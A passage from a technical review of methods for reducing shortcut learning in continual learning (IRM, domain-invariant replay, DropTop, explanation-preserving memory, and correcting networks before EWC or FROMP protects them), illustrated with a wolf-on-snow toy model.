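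The digits themselves were not too hard, since ordinary IRM reached 67.5% on the reversed colours when it had both environments at once. It also reached 67.2% with a single environment of 50,000 images after an algorithm had divided them into artificial environments, compared with 9.7% without that division. Colour is misleading in one image out of ten, and those exceptions presumably made a useful division possible. With only 1,000 images, the algorithm hardly helped, and accuracy was 12.7%.

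The single-environment result may be more useful for EWC and FROMP, because the wildlife group could apply the same procedure to the daytime pictures before it has any night pictures, and then protect the corrected network. Alesiani and colleagues did not test this over a sequence of tasks.

### Invariance with stored examples

A more recent approach gets its comparison between environments from stored images. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*, add two terms to replay. One penalises differences between tasks, which it measures on the current data and the stored images together. The other keeps each old task's statistics close to their original values. In the best of their five versions, the first term is

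$$P = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t\le s}\left(\|\mu_t-\bar\mu\|^2+\|\Sigma_t-\bar\Sigma\|_F^2\right)$$

where $s$ is the number of tasks so far, $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of the network's features on task $t$, and the bars denote averages over tasks. The method has to know which task each stored image came from, but it needs no shortcut labels.

They tested it on six datasets, including images of rotated digits, images of tissue from several hospitals and data on forest cover, always on a kind of data the network had not seen in training. Average scores were 50.4% for plain sequential training, 52.0% for EWC, 62.8% for the best existing replay method and 64.7% for the new method. FDR, which resembles FROMP in penalising output changes on stored examples, scored 61.2%. FDR's lead over EWC comes almost entirely from the rotated digits and the forest data. On the hospital images,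 EWC scored two points higher than FDR.

None of these datasets had a planted shortcut, so higher scores on new kinds of data are only indirect evidence that the network relied less on shortcuts. Judging by the two-weight model, the penalty would work if the daytime pictures were followed by night pictures that show neither snow nor grass. Snow varies a great deal in the first batch and not at all in the second, so matching the covariances would shrink the snow feature, whereas plain training and EWC would leave the snow weight unchanged. But if the next batch is the winter survey, where half the pictures are again on snow and all of them show wolves, the penalty has no effect because the features have the same statistics in both batches.

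The method would be hard to add to EWC without also adding a memory. Janetzky and colleagues tried simpler versions that stored only summary statistics of the old features, losses or gradients. On three of the datasets, these averaged between 18.3% and 41.5%, compared with 38.0% for plain training. The full version of the best method averaged 62.2% on the same three. Much of that difference is due to replay, since an existing replay method reached 57.4%. FROMP already runs stored images through the current network at every step, so computing the penalty would add little computation. However, its borderline examples might misrepresent a task's average features.

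### Suppressing the strongest features

DropTop, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*, introduced, changes the features during training. It is meant for online learning, where the network sees each image only once unless it stores it. The method assumes that shortcuts are easy to learn and therefore produce the strongest activations. It needs no shortcut labels:

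1. For each training image, DropTop multiplies the activations of the network's first and last layers to find the regions that the network responds to most.
2. It sets the strongest $\kappa$ per cent of these regions to zero in the first layer's output, so the network has to classify the image without them.
3. It alternates between slightly higher and slightly lower values of $\kappa$ for each class, and keeps whichever reduces the loss on stored images significantly faster.

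At test time the network uses all its features. Across five replay methods and five test sets, DropTop raised average accuracy by 5.3% and reduced forgetting by 6.5%, both in relative terms. For example, with ordinary replay on a set of ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 48.9%.

Kim, Park and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs with the background removed, to check whether they relied less on backgrounds. DropTop raised accuracy with ordinary replay from 32.8% to 35.9% on these photographs, which the researchers present as evidence that it removes the shortcut. But accuracy rose by almost as much on the original photographs. Averaged over the five replay methods, removing the background lowered accuracy by 9.4 points without DropTop and 9.1 points with it. The networks therefore became better at the task in general but depended on the background about as much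 as before. Dropping the strongest features gave accuracy 1.8 points higher than dropping random ones, on average over the ordinary test sets. The choice of features therefore matters, but perhaps not because they are shortcuts.

The third step could also be counterproductive. If every stored picture of a wolf has snow in it, hiding the snow makes those pictures harder to classify, and DropTop may then hide less. The method would also hide the animal itself in any picture where the animal produces the strongest response.

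DropTop could be combined with FROMP fairly easily, since FROMP has a memory that can be used to adjust $\kappa$. With EWC, $\kappa$ would have to be adjusted on current data. Kim, Park and colleagues considered only methods with replay and did not try either combination.

### Preserving the network's explanations

*Remembering for the Right Reasons*, by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021), adds a different kind of target to the memory. For each stored image, it also stores a saliency map, which marks the regions that most influenced the network's prediction. During later tasks, it penalises the difference between the current map and the stored one:

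$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal M}\left\|I_\theta(x)-I_{\text{old}}(x)\right\|_1$$

where $I_\theta(x)$ is the current network's map for image $x$ and $\mathcal M$ is the memory. The method needs no shortcut labels, but it preserves attention to the snow as readily as attention to the animal.

In the two-weight model, the contributions $w_cx_c$ and $w_sx_s$ can stand in for a saliency map. For a wolf on snow, the shortcut network has contributions of 0.5 from the animal and 4 from the snow. If the weights change to $(4.5, 0)$, the contributions become 4.5 and 0. The prediction is the same, so FROMP's penalty on this picture is zero, but the explanation penalty is $4+4 = 8$. Preserving explanations therefore discourages a correction that FROMP would allow.

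The same property is useful once someone has corrected the network. FROMP needs an exception in its memory to stop the shortcut from returning. The explanation penalty does not need one, because it grows whenever the reasons for a prediction change, even if the prediction stays the same. Real saliency maps are much cruder than these contributions and may not clearly separate an animal from the snow around it. Elisha and colleagues' targets, based on typical features of each class, are one way to reduce the risk of preserving a wrong explanation.

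### Correcting the network before protecting it

Computing EWC's Fisher values on a balanced set of pictures, an idea that BGS and LwS might suggest, makes matters worse in the two-weight model. With equal numbers of all four kinds of picture and the old weights $(0.5, 2)$, the snow weight's Fisher value rises from 0.043 to 0.079, because the network is less certain about the exceptions. The snow weight still gets four times as much protection as the animal weight. A balanced set helps only if the network also learns from the set's labels.

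The group could therefore retrain the output layer on a balanced memory first, and only then compute the Fisher values and store the weights as EWC's new anchor. In the deeper version of the model, the retraining sets the connection $w_s$ to zero but leaves the snow detector $a_s$ in place. EWC can protect this kind of correction, but that would help less when every task has its own output layer, because each new layer could connect to the detector again.

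FROMP may need an even smaller change. Suppose it stores a wolf on snow and a husky on snow. With the old network's predictions as targets, the only solution is the old weights. If the group replaces the one wrong prediction with a confident correct one, the two conditions become

$$w_c+2w_s = 4.5, \qquad -w_c+2w_s = -4.5$$

and the only solution is $(4.5, 0)$. The group needs only the ordinary label "husky" for this, not a label for snow. It does need the exception to be in the memory, and choosing examples by their loss, as LwS does, would find it more reliably than FROMP's ranking.

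The closest method with published results, DER++, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 18–22% on Capitani and colleagues' face sequences. But it stored randomly chosen images, so it had few exceptions to learn from, and it kept the old network's wrong outputs as targets alongside the correct labels. Testing FROMP with loss-based selection and corrected targets on the same sequences would show whether removing both problems is enough.
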